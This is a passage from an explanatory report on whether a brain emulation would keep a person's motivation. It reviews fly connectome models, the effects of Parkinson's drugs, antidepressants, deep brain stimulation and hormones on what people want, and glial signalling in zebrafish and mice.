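| Minnick and colleagues | The tendency to approach or avoid, and the strength of each leg's movements | The rule for turning by smell, and the basic pattern of steps |
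| Muñoz Arias | Feeding movements, a leg reflex, and signals for escape, steering and flight power | Coordinated walking, stable flight and a detector that triggers take-off |

The leg reflex was the most robust result. If something pushes a fly's leg, sensors in the joint activate muscles that resist the push. Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with various motors and artificial muscles, and the reflex still worked in 39 of 40 arrangements. But neither nervous system could hold the fly upright or coordinate its six legs. He suggests that synapse counts are a poor measure of real synaptic strengths, that the body model may be wrong, or that the missing neuromodulators and direct electrical junctions are essential. The experiments cannot tell us which explanation is right, so they don't show that coordination depends on chemistry.

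### Hunger, arousal and mating drive

None of these models reproduces hunger or thirst. Shiu and colleagues report that hunger in flies acts mostly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they contact. In the model, a researcher sets how fast the sugar-sensing neurons fire. A higher rate could imitate a hungry fly, but the effect of hunger would then come from the researcher's choice, not from the model. A thirsty fly extends its mouthparts to water, but when Minnick and colleagues stimulated only the water-sensing neurons in their model, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, stayed silent.

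A small chemical change could have a large effect on such a circuit. Shiu's equations imply that if a neuromodulator raised a neuron's resting voltage by 1 mV, the neuron would need about 140 active synapses to fire instead of 160. A neuron that had been just below its threshold would start to fire, even though the wiring diagram had not changed.

Background activity, which is closer to arousal, can reverse a neuron's effect. Minnick and colleagues stimulated a steering neuron on the left side of their virtual fly. With no sensory input, the fly turned 219 degrees to the right. With the same wiring and moderate input to its smell receptors, it turned 86 degrees to the left, which is the direction real flies turn.

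Muñoz Arias found a similar effect with touch. When he touched one antenna of the fly with the male nervous system, it usually backed away if it had no signal to walk. With a moderate signal it stopped, and with a strong one it only slowed down. The wiring seems to contain a sensible way of weighing a disturbance against an existing goal. But he set the strength of the signal himself, and a difference in motivation between two animals could lie entirely in that strength. Critics of the wiring view predict roughly this division between how an animal weighs its goals and how strong those goals are.

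The evidence that wiring predicts behaviour is stronger for mating drive. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, compared male and female fly brains and found 262 types of neuron only in the male and 69 only in the female. Another 114 types differed between the sexes, and 7,205 looked the same. Males and females behave very differently around a potential mate, so some of what makes a male court probably lies in the circuits that differ, and a connectome would capture it. However, the map alone does not show how strongly a particular male will pursue a female on a given day, and none of the three virtual flies courts.

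The evidence on learned preferences also looks promising. Minnick and colleagues used a simulated punishment signal to weaken certain synapses while a virtual fly smelled an odour. All 20 virtual flies reached the source of the smell before training, and none did afterwards. This fits Hayworth's view that synapses store what an animal has learned to want. But the researchers generated the punishment signal and chose which synapses it could change, so the simulated brain did not determine what counted as bad. In the original network, punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, and the learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers weakened the overactive synapses.

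### One animal's temperament

No worm or fly model has reproduced the temperament of an individual animal. Randi and colleagues combined data from 113 worms into a single atlas, although the size, timing and even direction of responses varied between trials and between worms. Each adult fly map comes from one animal, but the models built on these maps have so far aimed to reproduce typical fly behaviour. If they succeeded, they would meet something like the roadmap's criterion 4 for a few behaviours, but a copy of a person needs at least criterion 5.

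Wiring can affect individual behaviour. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber et al., 2020) found that flies walked more directly towards objects when the wiring of one group of visual neurons was more asymmetrical. Creating the asymmetry artificially had the same effect. These differences were not inherited, so a builder could not predict them from the genome but could find them by scanning the individual brain. This is the best evidence from flies for Hayworth's account of character, though it concerns how an animal orients itself, not how much it wants to reach anything.

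Muñoz Arias compared the nervous systems of a male and a female fly. The male one began to extend its mouthparts 54 to 81 milliseconds after tasting sugar, and the female one after 75 to 306. This is weak evidence of a difference in temperament, because the two maps also differ in how they were made. The male map contains 124 million synapses and the female map 42 million, mostly because the two teams detected synapses differently, and Muñoz Arias had to choose a different strength per synapse for each. He also cites work on the fly's internal compass in which differences between reconstructions were about as large as differences between animals.

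To test whether a connectome captures temperament, researchers would have to record the habits of a group of flies, map each fly's nervous system by the same method, build a model from each map, and check whether each model behaves more like the fly it was built from than like the others. The recorded habits should include how long a hungry fly keeps searching for food that isn't there, because this persistence is much closer to human motivation than any reflex that existing connectome models have reproduced so far.

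## What drugs, hormones and brain stimulation do to what people want

No worm or fly model yet has drives of its own, but doctors routinely change the brain chemistry of living people. A drug that imitates dopamine leaves a patient's wiring almost unchanged, at least at first. If the patient starts to want something new, they resemble an emulation with the right connectome and the wrong chemistry. Treatments that change hormones or electrical activity allow similar comparisons. Many people who receive these treatments stay much as they were, but some develop desires strong enough to ruin their lives.

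### A new appetite for gambling

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys neurons that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits. Patients usually take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

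*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Weintraub and Mamikonyan, 2019) describes a patient, Ms. A, who was diagnosed at 51 and began taking the dopamine agonist pramipexole. She was conscientious and had never gambled much, usually allowing herself $40 for an occasional casino trip with friends. Within four to six months she was going more often and overspending. Over the next two years, her neurologist raised the dose from 0.25 mg to 1 mg three times a day, and she lost $1 million, took money from the family business and gained 40 pounds.

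When she stopped taking the drug, the urges to gamble and overeat disappeared within 10 to 14 days. Similar behaviour returned when she briefly tried a second agonist, ropinirole, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

Ms. A knew throughout that what she was doing was wrong and harmful, so her values seem to have survived even though her motivation changed. She also felt driven to eat but no longer enjoyed even her favourite dishes, so a want can apparently grow stronger while the pleasure of satisfying it fades. An emulation with the same fault could remember her life and sincerely state her principles, but still spend all her money.

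She is only one patient, and she wasn't typical. She had a long history of depression and anxiety, and when the gambling began she was also taking bupropion, an antidepressant that itself affects dopamine.

### How many patients change

Estimates of how often people on Parkinson's drugs develop impulse control problems depend on whom researchers study and for how long. Weintraub and Mamikonyan report results from the DOMINION study, in which researchers interviewed each patient once. A team led by Jean-Christophe Corvol in Paris followed patients for about three years on average, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson's disease* followed a Norwegian group with matched controls for four years. To separate the drugs' effects from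 those of the disease, *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared healthy people with patients who had not yet started treatment.

| Study | Participants | Share with a compulsive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINION | 3,090 medicated patients in the US and Canada | 17.1% of those on agonists, 6.9% of the others |
| Corvol's team | 411 patients within five years of diagnosis | New cases over five years: 52% of people who had ever used agonists, 12% of people who had not |
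| *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson's disease* | A population-based group of patients, with controls | New cases over four years: 23% of patients, whose overall risk was more than four times that of controls |
| *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* | 168 untreated patients and 143 healthy people | 18.5% of patients, 20.3% of healthy people |

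If agonists caused the whole difference in the DOMINION study, about one in ten of the people taking them at the time had a disorder because of the drugs. Corvol's figure is much higher because it includes everyone who developed a problem at any point in five years, even those who later recovered. His participants were also relatively young, with an average age of 62, and younger patients are more prone to these disorders. Even so, if about half of long-term users are susceptible, they are hard to dismiss as a few unusual people.

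The untreated patients were no more impulsive than healthy people, so the disease alone probably isn't the cause. But one healthy person in five reported some relevant behaviour on the short questionnaire, which also covered excessive hobbies and aimless wandering, so many people who screen positive have nothing like Ms. A's problem. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 349 studies, found that most estimates of how common these behaviours are fall between 15% and 35%, though some East Asian studies reported about 6% and several studies elsewhere reported more than 50%.

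Patients also under-report these behaviours. Wolfschlag and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which relatives reported excessive sexual behaviour in 55% of patients, while only 17% of patients reported it themselves. A team testing an emulation would have the same problem if it relied on the emulation's self-reports.

### The same drugs in people without Parkinson's

Patients with certain benign tumours of the pituitary gland take dopamine agonists to lower the hormone prolactin. They don't have the brain damage that Parkinson's causes, so they are in some ways a better comparison for an emulation. Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, pooled ten studies with 1,247 participants. The odds of an impulse control disorder were 2.39 times as high in patients taking the drugs as in people who were not (95% confidence interval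 1.78 to 3.21).

The increase was clearest for sexual behaviour and for punding, which is repeating a purposeless activity for hours. Gambling and shopping showed no clear increase. All the studies had a serious risk of bias, mostly because they compared existing groups of patients at one point in time and relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour. High prolactin suppresses sex hormones, so the increase in sexual behaviour may instead come from successful treatment restoring patients' normal desire.

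Six studies also used the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a personality questionnaire with scores from 30 to 120. Patients on agonists scored only 1.4 points higher on average (confidence interval −0.4 to 3.3), so there may have been no difference. The drugs seem to have changed what some people did more than how people described their character, which is another reason not to judge a copy's motives by questionnaires.

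### Why one person gambles and another does not

People respond differently to the same chemical change. Weintraub and Mamikonyan's risk factors for impulsive behaviours include a personal or family history of gambling or heavy drinking and a taste for novelty. In one study of newly diagnosed patients starting dopaminergic drugs, genetic differences accounted for 57% of the variation in who developed these behaviours. A person's genome could therefore help a builder estimate how sensitive an emulation of that person would be to an error in its dopamine system.

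Living in the United States rather than Canada was also associated with a higher risk in the DOMINION study, which may reflect differences in the opportunities people had. Ms. A already knew casinos when the drug made them irresistible. It is plausible that her past experience determined what she came to want and that the drug determined how strongly she wanted it. This fits Byrnes's proposed division between learned associations and the circuits that steer them. But it also partly supports the wiring view, since a copy without her memories of slot machines might have craved something else.

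Early Parkinson's damages the dopamine system more in the upper part of the striatum, which is important for movement, than in the lower part, which is important for reward. According to the "overdose" hypothesis, a dose of dopamine medication that restores movement overstimulates the healthier reward circuits. Anyone tuning an emulation's dopamine circuits, as the specialists do in Hayworth's fictional revival, could make the same mistake. If only the upper striatum were underactive, raising dopamine everywhere could restore normal walking but also cause a gambling problem.

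Most commonly used agonists also act more strongly than levodopa on D3 receptors, which are plentiful in the lower striatum. In the DOMINION study, 14% of patients taking an agonist without levodopa had a disorder, compared with 7% of patients taking levodopa alone. The study did not assign treatments at random, but the difference suggests that modelling only the overall amount of dopamine signalling would be too coarse. A builder may need to know how many receptors of each type the person had, and where.

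### What happens after patients stop

Ms. A recovered in two weeks, but many patients take much longer. Corvol's team followed 30 people with a disorder who stopped taking agonists, and after a year half of them no longer had it. In a 2017 conference report, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues found that the disorders remained common even in patients who had cut their daily dose by more than half. In the Norwegian group, the behaviours resolved in nearly 30% of patients during follow-up and persisted in 13%.

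Ms. A's bankruptcy and strained family relationships did not reverse, and some wants may also outlast the drug because the patient learned new habits while taking it. If so, correcting an emulation's chemistry would not necessarily undo what it had learned because of the error.

Some patients who stop taking dopamine agonists develop a withdrawal syndrome with anxiety, panic attacks, depression and cravings for the drug. Weintraub and Mamikonyan cite a study in which patients who had brain surgery and stopped their agonists became less compulsive but more apathetic. They place apathy and impulse control disorders at opposite ends of a single range, from too little dopamine signalling to too much. In an emulation, an error towards apathy may be the most likely to go unnoticed, because an inactive copy would not cause obvious problems such as debts.

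### Antidepressants and personality scores

The best evidence on personality, as opposed to motivation, comes from a randomised trial. In *Personality change during depression treatment*, Tang and colleagues (2009) assigned 120 adults with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy. Paroxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), which slows the removal of serotonin after cells release it. They measured extraversion and neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood.

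Depressed people tend to rate themselves as more neurotic than they do when they are well, so a fall in neuroticism could be a sign of recovery. Tang and colleagues therefore compared patients whose depression had improved by the same amount. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion. These ratios are so high partly because the placebo patients' personality scores barely changed. Their neuroticism scores fell by only 0.18 standard deviations, while their depression scores fell by 1.2.

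*Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (2016) strengthens the case that the drug changes character directly. Paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did after the researchers adjusted for changes in three measures of psychological symptoms. Neither result proves a direct effect, because statistical adjustment can't account for changes in depression that the measures miss. Both results also rely on patients' descriptions of themselves, so they don't show whether friends would have noticed a difference.

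Cognitive therapy also changed personality scores more than placebo did, although its advantage on neuroticism was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for improvement in depression. Traits can therefore change through talk therapy as well as through drugs. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023) found that patients on either treatment became less neurotic and less impulsive within six weeks. But everyone in that trial had depression and received an active treatment, so it cannot separate a drug's effect on personality from the effect of recovering.

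Trials in healthy people avoid that difficulty. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial of 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. Half took 10 mg of escitalopram, another SSRI, every day for four weeks, and the other half took a placebo. On the main questionnaire, neuroticism fell by 3.0 points with escitalopram and rose by 1.0 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Extraversion changed by almost the same amount in both groups. Agreeableness rose slightly with escitalopram, but the researchers tested so many traits that this result isn't convincing.

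This result is compatible with a modest effect. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in neuroticism runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 1. Participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 21, so the trial rules out a large change but not a fall of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial also lasted only four weeks. In an earlier trial that Knorr and colleagues describe, 51 healthy people took paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks, and those on the drug had fewer negative feelings and became more sociable.

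If an emulation's serotonin system were wrong by about as much as an SSRI changes it, its family would probably still recognise it. It might be calmer than the original, and its family might be pleased. The error might therefore go unreported, even though the emulation would not be the faithful copy the person asked for.

### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send regular electrical pulses into part of the brain. For Parkinson's disease, the target is often the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. The treatment changes a circuit's activity more directly than its chemistry, so it resembles an emulation that gets one circuit's activity level wrong.

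Some studies report changes in personality. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015) tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients rated themselves as less persistent, and their relatives rated them as thinking ahead less. The study had no comparison group, and because it used more than a dozen scales, some differences are more likely to have arisen by chance. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), patients and close relatives looked back and agreed that the patients had become less conscientious and more neurotic. However, 15 of the 32 patients had received a levodopa pump instead of electrodes, so stimulation cannot account for all the changes.

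Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, studied 49 patients and their care partners. After deep brain stimulation surgery, ratings went up for the characteristics that patients had most feared losing. A team testing an emulation could likewise ask people before the scan which of their traits matter most to them.

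Researchers disagree about how well the wider evidence supports the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality. Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether ethicists had good empirical grounds for treating personality change as an established effect of stimulation. In their review *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) point to a lack of randomised trials. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) agree that claims should match the evidence, but argue that even the trials Gilbert and colleagues want might not show whether stimulation directly causes a change.

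After surgery to implant a brain stimulator, patients usually take much less dopaminergic medication, which can itself change their behaviour. Someone whose tremor has gone may also go out more or refuse help they used to need. A trial that randomly assigned people to have surgery now or later could measure the combined effect of the stimulation and these other changes, but not the effect of the stimulation alone.

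Switching the stimulator on and off in the same patient is a better test of that. Weintraub and Mamikonyan cite research in which patients facing a difficult conflict between options chose more impulsively with the stimulator on, whether or not they had taken their medication. This is good evidence that stimulation can influence a decision, but a change in a laboratory choice is much smaller than a change of character. Most studies find that compulsive behaviour improves after surgery, probably because patients take less medication. Stimulation may cause or worsen it in a minority of patients, but the evidence is too weak to say how often.

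Psychiatric treatment may be intended to change the person. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023), people whose obsessive thoughts subside can act more in line with their own desires. A change in motivation may therefore let them live more by their own values. The paper's review of the field describes many ethical worries about personality as "largely speculative".

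### Hormones that change wants

Leptin is the clearest example of a single missing chemical changing what someone wants. Fat cells release it into the blood, and the hypothalamus responds by reducing hunger. A few people inherit faulty copies of the leptin gene and make no working leptin. They are constantly hungry from early childhood and become severely obese.

In *Effects of Recombinant Leptin Therapy in a Child with Congenital Leptin Deficiency* (1999), Farooqi and colleagues gave daily leptin injections to a nine-year-old girl who was born with a deficiency of the hormone and weighed 94 kg. Her appetite fell, and she lost about 16 kg in a year. In *Leptin Regulates Striatal Regions and Human Eating Behavior* (2007), Farooqi and colleagues scanned the brains of two adolescents with the same condition. Before treatment, activity in a reward region correlated with how much they liked the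 food in pictures, even when they had just eaten. After seven days of leptin, the correlation appeared only when they had been fasting.

These studies were tiny because the condition is rare, and they had no placebo group, but the effect is too large and quick to be a placebo response. The patients did not have to learn anything about food for the hormone to work. Their brains apparently already had most of what they needed to feel full, but lacked the signal.

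An emulation that left out all hormones would, in effect, set leptin to zero. Unless its builders compensated for this elsewhere, a person who had rarely thought about food might wake up ravenous. Copying the wiring of the hypothalamus accurately would not prevent this and might even guarantee it, because the copied circuit would respond to the lack of leptin as the original would.

The testosterone evidence is a reason not to generalise too quickly from leptin. In a small early experiment, a single dose made 16 young women worse on average at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Nadler and colleagues (2019), in *Does testosterone impair men's cognitive empathy?*, gave testosterone or a placebo to 643 men in two trials and found no effect on the same kind of test. These trials were not an exact replication, because the first experiment involved only women, but they make a general effect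 on empathy much less likely.

Longer treatment has a clearer effect on desire. In *Effects of Testosterone Treatment in Older Men*, Snyder and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 790 men aged 65 or over with low testosterone to use a testosterone gel or a placebo for a year. The hormone moderately increased sexual desire and activity and slightly improved mood, but it did not significantly improve vitality on the trial's main measure. So an emulation with too little testosterone might lose some interest in sex, but there is little reason to expect it to lose its ambitions or sympathies.

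Hormones can also affect wants that seem unrelated to their main function. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Hendershot and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 adults low doses of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks. The drug reduced craving for alcohol and the number of drinks people had on the days they drank, but not the number of days they drank. The trial was too small and short to show how many people would benefit or whether craving would return after treatment. If larger trials confirm the result, a body model that treats gut hormones as relevant only to eating would be too narrow.

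### How much of the body to simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom expected body chemistry to be relatively simple to model. They distinguished an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels almost exactly like the original. They did not regard the body as a major bottleneck, because early emulations would need only an adequate one. They suggested that simple models of nutrients and hormones might be enough if anyone wanted the emulation to respond realistically to hunger and eating.

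Simulating the body's roughly 600 muscles would take an estimated 10^14 operations per second. A human brain at level 5 would take an estimated 10^22, or 100 million times as many. Hormones change slowly, so simulating them would add little to the total. The body model would need more computing power if it had to include protein interactions, since there may be about 650,000 kinds of these in humans.

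Leptin only partly supports this judgement. A single slowly changing number could represent its level in the blood, but the emulation would also need neurons with leptin receptors and the right response to the hormone. Those belong to the model of the brain, where Sandberg and Bostrom expected neuromodulation to be a sizeable challenge. The roadmap also treats a realistic response to hunger as optional, but anyone trying to preserve motivation would need to include it.

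The body model could leave out much else. Most of the body's serotonin is in the gut, for instance, but very little of it crosses from the blood into the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed focusing on substances that do cross. This is a sensible way to start, although it would miss signals that reach the brain through nerves.

An individual's hormones should also be easier to match than their receptors. Doctors could take blood samples during the year before the scan, at different times of day and after meals, exercise and stress. The simulated body could then follow that person's usual pattern rather than an average one. No comparable test exists for the number of dopamine receptors on each neuron in a living brain.

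People with spinal cord injuries offer some evidence about how nerve signals from the body affect emotion. These patients remain who they were, but their emotions could still be weaker. Hohmann (1966), in *Some effects of spinal cord lesions on experienced emotional feelings*, interviewed 25 men with these injuries. Many said they felt less anger and fear than before, especially if the injury was high on the cord, where it cuts off signals from more of the body. This seemed to support the old theory that emotions depend on sensing changes in the body.

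Later work did not support this. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988), in *Autonomic arousal feedback and emotional experience*, found that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, and many felt some emotions more strongly than before. Both studies relied on people comparing their present feelings with memories from before their injury, so neither is conclusive. Together they suggest that bodily feedback may add to some emotions, but that people can feel strong emotions without most of it.

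An emulation could therefore probably manage with a crude model of sensations from the limbs and trunk. But spinal injury leaves the bloodstream intact, along with the vagus nerve, which connects many organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, so the patients' brains still receive leptin, cortisol and signals from the gut. We can learn little from them about an emulation with no body chemistry.

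### What the human cases can tell a builder

In the DOMINION study, 83% of the people taking agonists had no impulse control disorder when researchers interviewed them. Even Ms. A kept her memories and her conscience, and her old motivation returned when she stopped taking the drug. Healthy people on escitalopram changed so little that the effect was hard to detect. On an optimistic reading, these results suggest that most copies would probably have much the same character as the original if their chemistry were wrong by about as much as a typical medicine changes it.

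Pessimists would answer that Ms. A's life fell apart because of a drug that acts mainly on one family of receptors. Doctors could not have predicted that she would react so badly, and about half of agonist users may develop some disorder over five years. Someone who will be copied only once cannot rely on the average outcome. The human evidence seems to show that overall personality is fairly robust to a moderate chemical error, but that particular wants can change a great deal.

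Even this conclusion depends on comparing medicines with errors in a model, and medicines are not a random sample of chemical changes. They are likely to be among the milder ones, because companies and regulators reject drugs that make most people unrecognisable, and doses are adjusted to what patients can tolerate. Someone building an emulation who misjudged the strength of a receptor tenfold would have no such safeguard.

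A living brain can also compensate for changes in its chemistry. When a drug stimulates certain receptors for weeks, neurons may reduce the number of those receptors or make them less sensitive, and other systems may adjust as well. Withdrawal symptoms are partly a result of this adaptation. An emulation would compensate only if its builders had included the processes responsible. A person might adjust to a small change in serotonin within weeks, but a copy without those processes would experience the full effect indefinitely. A copy with a faulty version of them might overcorrect.

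On the other hand, some drug effects would be worse than the equivalent error in a copy. An agonist tablet pushes many receptors in the same direction at once and wears off between doses, which causes swings that a steady error would not. Many of the patients also already had damaged dopamine systems or depression, so a copy of a healthy brain might cope better.

Some modelling errors have no biological counterpart. Software could release dopamine and never clear it away, or give a neuron a combination of receptors that no living cell has. No patient has had these conditions, so clinical studies cannot show whether they would produce a slightly different person, a seizure or no noticeable change.

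## Whether glia and gene expression can be left out

Most emulation plans model neurons but leave out glia, which don't fire spikes, and gene expression, which changes slowly and involves thousands of genes in every cell. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left detailed discussion of gene expression out of their review. At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex.

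An emulation could leave out either glia or gene expression and still have most of the person's memories. To judge whether it would also have the same motivation, a builder needs to know whether the missing part affects what an animal pursues, whether it holds information about the individual, and whether something simpler could replace it.

### How a fish gives up

The clearest evidence on glia comes from larval zebrafish, which keep their place in a current by swimming in the direction the scenery seems to drift. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) held fish still and projected moving stripes beneath them. At first, each attempt to swim moved the stripes backwards, as if the fish had advanced. Then the researchers switched this feedback off, so swimming had no effect. The fish swam harder for a while,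 stopped for tens of seconds, then tried again.

Giving up happens in four steps:

1. A small group of neurons in the hindbrain detects that a swim has failed and releases noradrenaline.
2. The noradrenaline raises the level of calcium inside astroglia, the fish's equivalent of astrocytes. Calcium falls slowly, so repeated failures add up.
3. When the level is high enough, the astroglia activate neurons that inhibit swimming.
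4. The calcium drains away, and the fish starts again.

When Mu and colleagues disabled the astroglia, the fish kept swimming to no effect. When they activated the astroglia artificially, the fish stopped.

In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) worked out how the third step happens. Astroglia release ATP, which cells also use for energy. Enzymes outside the cell convert it to adenosine, which excites the neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, and fish given caffeine spent less time passive, though they struggled about as often.

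The team also found that noradrenaline controls effort and quitting through different receptors. Blocking alpha-1 receptors made the fish much less likely to give up but didn't affect the initial burst of effort. Blocking beta receptors weakened the burst. The burst doesn't seem to need calcium signals in glia, so an emulation without glia might reproduce the extra effort after a setback but not the giving up.

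Drugs can affect many kinds of cell, so Chen and colleagues also bred fish whose astroglia made an extra protein that pumps calcium out. These fish stayed passive for less time but otherwise behaved normally, which is good evidence that the astroglia themselves matter. However, a fish resting for half a minute is very different from a person abandoning a career. Caffeine also only partly reduced the activity of the swim-suppressing neurons, so other signals may contribute.

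### Noradrenaline in mice and flies

In mice, too, noradrenaline can act on neurons through astrocytes. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied slices of mouse hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakens synapses by making them less likely to release transmitter. This effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the relevant receptor gene in about three-quarters of the astrocytes. It was unchanged when they instead deleted the gene in nearly 90% of neurons, although most neuroscientists had assumed that noradrenaline weakened synapses by binding to receptors on neurons.

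This is a strong result, although an experiment on a slice can't show how a mouse would behave. When the team suppressed calcium signals in astrocytes without deleting the receptor, about a fifth of the effect remained. They think this is because their method left some calcium signals intact, but they can't rule out a small direct effect on neurons.

Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, found a different kind of control in fruit fly larvae. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* explains that the larvae's astrocytes did not respond to dopamine until the researchers exposed them to the fly's version of noradrenaline. The astrocytes then put more dopamine receptors on their surface and began to respond. This change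 affects how well a larva turns itself over when placed on its side.

A builder can't use one rule for all astrocytes, because calcium in the fly's astrocytes increased neuronal activity, while in earlier studies astrocyte calcium had reduced it. Guttenplan told The Transmitter that researchers have to start thinking of astrocytes as cells "with their own rules".

Other experiments concern reward more directly. *Reducing astrocyte calcium in the nucleus accumbens core increases reward valuation* found that astrocytes in this reward region of the lower striatum influence how much a reward is worth to an animal. A review, *Glial-Dopamine crosstalk*, describes a sparse group of astrocytes there that became active as mice learned that a cue predicted a reward. When researchers reactivated that group with light, the mice approached the cue. Another review, *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs*,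 notes that activating many astrocytes with light may produce activity that never occurs naturally. The light experiment is therefore better evidence that glia can influence wanting than that they normally do so in this way.

Some of the drug effects in people may also depend on glia. According to WashU Medicine, Thomas Papouin, who led the mouse study, is checking whether existing drugs thought to act on neurons need astrocytes to work. If some antidepressants need astrocytes, an emulation with only neurons might respond wrongly to those drugs, even if every receptor on its neurons were correct.

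### Slow, cheap and important

Sandberg and Bostrom expected glia to be a minor problem to implement, and they seem to have been right about the computing. Glia would add 1% to the computation needed for neurons if an emulation had equal numbers of each, took the same work to update either kind of cell, and updated neurons every millisecond but glia every tenth of a second.

However, a slow signal can still control behaviour, particularly when the behaviour is itself slow. Persistence lasts for seconds at the least, and a signal that vanished within milliseconds could not keep count of failures over that time. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much can depend on it. Let A be the calcium level in a fish's astroglia. Each second of failed swimming adds 1 unit, and the calcium drains away with a time constant of 20 seconds:

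dA/dt = 1 − A/20, so A(t) = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) if A starts at zero

If the fish stops when A reaches 10, it gives up after about 14 seconds. With a threshold of 15, it continues for 28 seconds. With a threshold of 20 or more, it never gives up, because calcium drains away as fast as it builds up. A computer could track A with very little computation, but leaving it out would remove the difference between an animal that gives up easily and one that never does.

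Chen and colleagues note that noradrenaline activates astroglia across wide areas at nearly the same time, so in this model, one number per region for astroglial activity might be enough to reproduce the giving-up behaviour. But they add that the effect could still vary from place to place, for example because some regions have more adenosine receptors. One number per region also could not represent the sparse group of astrocytes in the mouse's reward region.

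"Minor" is a less convincing description of the research needed. Jolivet pointed out that computational models of glia are lacking, and a single astrocyte can influence around 100,000 synapses. Nobody can write a model of glia that needs little computing power until someone has worked out what the cells do in each region. Misha Ahrens, whose laboratory ran the zebrafish experiments, suggested to The Transmitter that astrocytes may help to maintain hunger, sleep and arousal. If he is right, the missing rules for how astrocytes behave are the ones a builder would most need to preserve motivation.

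### Whether glia hold personal information

Experience changes how glia behave, so a generic model of glia would miss differences between individuals. In *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance* (2025), Duque, Chen and colleagues briefly exposed larval zebrafish to ketamine. After the drug had gone, the fish still persevered for longer, and their astroglia responded less to failure. Two fish with the same wiring could therefore differ in persistence because their glia had changed in different ways.

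Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, found a trace of a specific experience in astrocytes. They gave mice three foot shocks in a chamber and returned them to it the next day. They labelled cells that switched on *Fos*, a gene that often becomes active when a cell responds strongly to an event. Few astrocytes switched on *Fos* after the shocks, but many did when the mice returned, especially in the amygdala. During the day in between, astrocytes there had increased their expression of two noradrenaline receptor genes, which prepared them to respond more strongly if the experience was repeated. Interfering with these astrocytes changed how stable and precise the memory was.

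A scan that ignored the receptors on astrocytes would miss which astrocytes a recent scare had prepared in this way. The loss might be small, because the trace lasts only for days. It could resemble the brief amnesia that Sandberg and Bostrom expected from losing the brain's electrical activity. It would matter more to someone scanned soon after a disaster.

Williamson, Kwon and colleagues found a similar group in the mouse hippocampus. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* recounts that learning switched on *Fos* in 2 to 4% of astrocytes there, and that artificially activating these astrocytes later made the mice recall the memory in a different setting. They cluster near the neurons that store the memory, so a builder might be able to identify them from the neurons. No one has shown that glia hold lasting information about an individual that a scan of neurons would miss.

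Long-term stress may have longer-lasting effects. In a *Nature* study, restraining mice for six hours a day for 18 days made them more fearful and reduced the activity of a gene called *EGFR* in some amygdala astrocytes. But the study used only males, and anonymous critics have questioned whether the cells were astrocytes. Michael Wheeler, who led the work, replied that the cells carried astrocyte markers and that several independent methods supported the conclusions.

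### Voles and the genes for attachment

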